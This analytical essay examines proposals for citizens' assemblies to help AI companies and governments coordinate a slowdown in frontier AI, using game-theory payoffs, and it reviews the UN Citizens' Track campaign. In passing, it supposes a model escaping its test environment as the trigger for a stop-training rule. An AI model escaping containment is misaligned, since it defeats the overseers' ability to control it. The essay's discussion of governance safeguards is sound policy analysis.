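### Why companies that want to slow down might still race

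Landemore and Tang start from the claim that AI companies and governments would rather slow down together than race. Each keeps racing because it fears the others will not slow down. This happens among companies and between the United States and China. The two contests are connected because American companies and officials use the fear of China as their main argument against binding regulation. If the governments stopped racing, the companies would lose that excuse.

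Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag and eat for days, but only if everyone stays at their post. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he no longer trusts the others to stay.

Some invented numbers show how much faith is necessary. Suppose there are two companies, and each outcome has the following value to the company making the choice:

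| The company's choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will pace. On average, pacing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pacing is better only when 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p must exceed two thirds. A company that puts the chance at 75% will pace, but one that puts it at 60% will race, because racing is then worth 2.6 and pacing only 2.4, even though it would like both companies to pace.

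Having more companies makes this harder. If there are five, and one defector is enough to ruin the slowdown, each company must be more than two thirds sure that all four rivals will slow down. If it thinks each rival is 90% likely to do so, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or about 65.6%, just below the two-thirds threshold.

Suppose the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner gets a lasting commercial or military lead. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. Even a company that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing, because 5 is more than 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which assurance cannot solve. Landemore and Tang say that the AI race is not a simple prisoner's dilemma, and their argument for an assembly depends on that claim being true.

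The change from one game to the other is gradual, as the required confidence rises with the value of racing alone:

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will pace |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 67% |
| 3.5 | More than 80% |
| 3.9 | More than 95% |
| 5 | No level is enough |

### Which payoffs are true

Landemore and Tang think racing alone is worth less than a shared slowdown because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That depends on how likely ruin is and how bad the company or government thinks it would be. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic whom Tang quotes, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose a company that races alone has a 10% chance of ruin and otherwise gets 5. If it counts ruin as 0, the same as falling behind, racing alone is worth 4.5 on average, and it races.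 If it counts ruin as −10, racing alone is worth 3.5, and it will slow down if it is more than 80% sure its rival will too. Two leaders who agree on the chance of ruin can therefore have different incentives because they disagree about how bad it would be.

Each side's behaviour depends on the payoffs it believes in. A government that expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage may value winning at far more than 5, and an assembly's opinion won't necessarily change that.

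The chief executives' statements are only weak evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt. In the first table, a company that races gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if the rival doesn't, so even a company that plans to race benefits when its rival slows down, and might call for pacing. Letting evaluators in is better evidence, since a company planning to race in secret would have more to lose from it.

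If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty worth 2 would reduce the value of racing alone from 5 to 3 and turn the game back into a stag hunt. Repetition can also help, because a company that cheats may face retaliation later. With these payoffs, companies that resume racing for good after any cheating can deter one another from cheating if the contest has at least a one in three chance of continuing after each round. But this assumes that no one can win outright by cheating once, which is what people who expect a decisive lead worry about.

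### What a trusted witness would add

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness all sides trust. They think the new evaluators provide some of the verification. But AI companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so their reports can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

A small calculation supports them on this. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its rival is pacing, and an evaluator then reports that it is. If the evaluator would report this 95% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the chance that the rival is pacing rises to about 83%. That is enough for the company to pace when the payoff from racing alone is 3. If the rival can pressure the evaluator, raising the chance of a false report to 80%, the chance that the rival is pacing rises only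 to 54%, and the company keeps racing.

Under these proposals, a representative assembly of citizens would serve as an independent witness to frontier AI development. Its members would have no stake in any company, and if they were selected at random, nobody could choose them for their loyalty. They could plausibly replace the companies in deciding which risks are acceptable, but it is harder to see how they would establish the facts. Ordinary citizens can't inspect a data centre or test a model, so they would depend on evaluators as everyone else does. The assembly would be most useful if the evaluators worked for it and the companies could not edit their reports.

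A global assembly would also need the trust of both the US and Chinese governments. If it had 100 members and matched the world's population, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States, which American politicians might not like. Taiwan would have roughly a one in four chance of having any member. Citizens of an authoritarian state may not feel free to contradict their government, which would give the other side little reason to treat them as independent.

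### A consultation in three stages

Landemore had already set out a way to build up to a global assembly in an essay that August, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She proposes starting with the chatbots people already use. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion users, and could ask them what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months, with separate results for each region so that real disagreements stay visible.

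People would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore expects this last stage to take years and suggests the United Nations (UN) as convener.

She accepts that chatbot users may not represent humanity, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is a good reason not to reject a flawed draft outright. But the corrections took more than a century in some countries, and a slowdown in AI may not provide that much time.

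The AI models that would read the answers are another source of bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the values of 25 leading models with survey results from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control them all.

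### What citizens can judge

The obvious objection is that randomly chosen people don't know enough about AI to decide how fast it should develop. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports the usual answer from its founder, Claudia Chwalisz: experts can say what is possible, and the public has to say what is desirable. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay from August, makes this more precise by separating four tasks:

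| Task | Suits an assembly? | Xiyue's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what society values and how much risk to accept | Yes | It calls for judgement about shared purposes, and there is time to think |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | No | It needs speed, special knowledge and possibly dangerous information |
| Responding to an emergency | Only in advance | Members can set limits within which officials then act quickly |
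| Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately | Yes | Members can compare what happened with agreed norms |

Xiyue's example of the first task is the French climate convention, which shows that citizens can discuss who should bear the cost of a policy. The match is imperfect because the French government had already chosen the emissions target, while an assembly on the pace of AI would have to choose the target itself.

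The division is useful but harder to apply in practice. Members might say that a company should not release a model with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, but evaluators can't measure a risk that small with any confidence. Somebody then has to decide whether to release a model that might be within the limit, which is again a judgement about acceptable risk. The assembly would therefore need to keep talking to the evaluators after it set the limit.

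Setting the pace also involves separate decisions for different kinds of AI. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records a Japanese television interview from two days before the September essay appeared. In it, Tang said that safe and useful kinds of AI, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that they should get the computing power that would have gone into poorly understood systems. An assembly could well endorse that principle, but applying it is difficult because the same general-purpose model can translate a letter and help build its successor.

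### Whether an assembly can keep up

Even if citizens can judge these questions, AI may change before they finish. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay advocating government by random selection, argues that such panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technological change. A standing panel could meet again within weeks, but new members would need time to learn, and keeping the same members for years would make them targets for lobbyists.

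Xiyue's answer is better, because citizens who set limits in advance don't have to meet during a crisis. They might decide, for example, that a company must stop training when a model escapes its test environment, and leave officials to enforce the rule. Such a rule only covers dangers that somebody has foreseen, so the assembly would have to review it regularly.

DemocracyNext suggests that the delay could be useful, because deliberation may slow decisions down just enough to make them legitimate and safe. This works if everyone waits for the result, but in the pacing game, a company that waits while its rival carries on gets 0. The assembly is supposed to make waiting safe, so its supporters can't assume that companies will wait for it to be set up. Landemore's quick online consultation partly addresses this problem, though it leaves out the long discussion among citizens that makes an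 assembly's judgement worth having.

### Secret evidence

Much of the evidence about the pace of frontier AI is confidential. Evaluators may see unreleased models, security weaknesses and research plans that a competitor would pay a great deal for. Xiyue warns that giving an assembly the details of an incident could be dangerous. Courts sometimes let jurors hear secret evidence, but it is hard to imagine the American government letting a panel with 17 Chinese members study the inner workings of its leading models, or China allowing the reverse.

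Tang wants every check on AI to be "thoroughly open and transparent". That is not quite compatible with giving evaluators employee-like access, which companies offer because the evaluators keep some information confidential. A partial solution is to publish the verdict and keep the details secret, since a rival deciding whether to pace its own development needs to know only whether the others are keeping to the agreed limits. The members of the assembly would then have to take the verdict on trust, but they could ask for two teams of evaluators from different countries to make separate assessments.

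### No power to bind a state

A global assembly would have no police or budget, and no parliament to turn its advice into law. Tang often cites Taiwan's 2024 assembly as a precedent, but it is doubtful that the assembly produced the law on scam advertisements. Even if it did, Taiwan had a government that could threaten Meta with fines, and nobody can fine China or the United States in the same way.

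Landemore compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She concedes that many signatories violate it daily. She argues that a norm gives countries something to organise around, and that those who refuse could lose access to joint safety research and favourable arrangements for chips. Governments would have to impose these penalties, which could change countries' incentives if the makers of the most important chips and chip-making equipment were based in participating countries. Without penalties, the comparison is less encouraging, because a norm that takes decades to gain influence is of little use against a danger that its supporters expect within years.

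Tang's own comparison, in the 15 September post, is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Tang says that investors forced companies to change their refrigerants only once the protocol had set an end date, and that breaking a deadlock takes shared rules as well as good intentions. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. This precedent supports international action, but the protocol was a binding agreement between governments, which is more than the assurance that the September essay offers as the way out of a stag hunt. An assembly might help persuade governments to negotiate such a treaty, though the experiments in Ireland and elsewhere suggest that its effect on public acceptance would be modest.

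### Who writes the briefing

Whoever briefs the members could largely decide the result. A briefing that presented the race as a stag hunt would naturally lead members to recommend coordinating the pace, while one that presented it as a prisoner's dilemma could lead them to recommend sanctions or even trying to win. Both briefings would rest on respectable theory, and few members could judge which payoffs were right.

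The question should also let members prefer the present pace, or a faster one, for the sake of medical treatments people are waiting for. Their choice is hard to predict, since discussion in Meta's 2023 forum made participants somewhat more positive about AI.

DemocracyNext reports that Chwalisz criticises AI companies for keeping control of the agenda in their own consultations. Landemore's plan would depend on the same companies for its first stage. She knows the risk, having advised OpenAI's 2023 grants programme, which she says "never amounted to anything close" to what the company's reach could support. As a safeguard, she would have the UN convene the final assembly. The organisers could also have Chinese and American experts write separate briefings, give each briefing to half of the members, and publish any difference in the results.

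Chwalisz prefers to start locally, where organisers know the context and people can see the effects. She and a co-author have pointed to more than 150 local schemes for governing AI. Starting locally is sensible for cameras in schools or software in social services. It doesn't help much with frontier models, because a city can refuse to buy a model but can't stop a company from training it.

### The Citizens' Track campaign

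A separate campaign with more modest aims, the Citizens' Track on AI, is trying to get citizens heard at the UN. It began with a round table in Geneva on 7 July 2026, according to Connected by Data (2026), the group that set up Britain's People's Panel on AI. The co-organisers included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign's website lists Connected by Data as interim secretariat, along with around 30 supporting organisations.

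The campaign targets the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the General Assembly created in August 2025. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies summarises the white paper he published with three co-authors in 2026. The four want international meetings to create "docking points", fixed stages at which negotiators consider evidence from public deliberations. They also ask funders to pay for community assemblies and for the organisations that would connect them to global talks, and ask practitioners to share good briefing material.

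The white paper says there is clear evidence that participation builds deep legitimacy and breaks geopolitical and corporate gridlock. The evidence on legitimacy is weaker than that, and the summary gives no case of a citizen panel ending a deadlock between states. The Global Citizens' Assembly brought 100 people from around the world together for more than 40 hours of learning before COP30, the UN climate conference of 2025. That shows an assembly across languages and cultures is possible, but provides little evidence of its effect on governments.

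Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives the campaign's specific requests:

- At the 2026 meeting, display the results of earlier public deliberations, give some of their participants a chance to speak, and set up video links so that citizens elsewhere can question experts.
- Ask the UN's scientific panel on AI to fill gaps in the evidence on public attitudes.
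- Choose questions that need wider discussion, and invite assemblies around the world to report on them to the 2027 meeting.
- In later years, give a transnational civic assembly a place on the agenda, and publish how public contributions changed the discussion.
- Include affected communities in checking whether governments keep their commitments.

None of this would let citizens set the pace of AI. It would be level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, which means the authority is free to ignore the advice. However, the request to track the effect of public contributions would make it easier to see when the authority had ignored them.

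Davies's best example of influence is much smaller. In 2025 Britain's education department commissioned classroom discussions on generative AI that gathered the views of more than 1,000 students in six weeks. He says they led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools, which the department controlled. By contrast, MAP-AI, a network that promotes wider participation in AI governance, describes the UN Dialogue as a space for discussion and for voluntary, non-binding commitments by states.

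### The response from the UN

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries. More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by describing AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan, and without consent". His remark is close to the campaign's own complaint, but it did not commit the UN to consulting anybody.

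The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of the meeting. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, unequal access to it, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The list does not include citizens' assemblies, though its last item includes "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means companies, campaign groups and academics.

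The Global Network Initiative reports that the co-chairs spoke at a session for civil society groups. The session was part of a wider gathering coordinated with the Citizens' Track, so this is some sign of official interest. On 31 July the campaign sent its recommendations for the next Dialogue, and five coalitions of civil society groups published theirs in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). In September the campaign began holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

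The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page says governments will meet the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community, and that the scientific panel's next report will inform the discussion. Campaigners can attend as civil society, but the page doesn't mention a separate track for randomly selected citizens.
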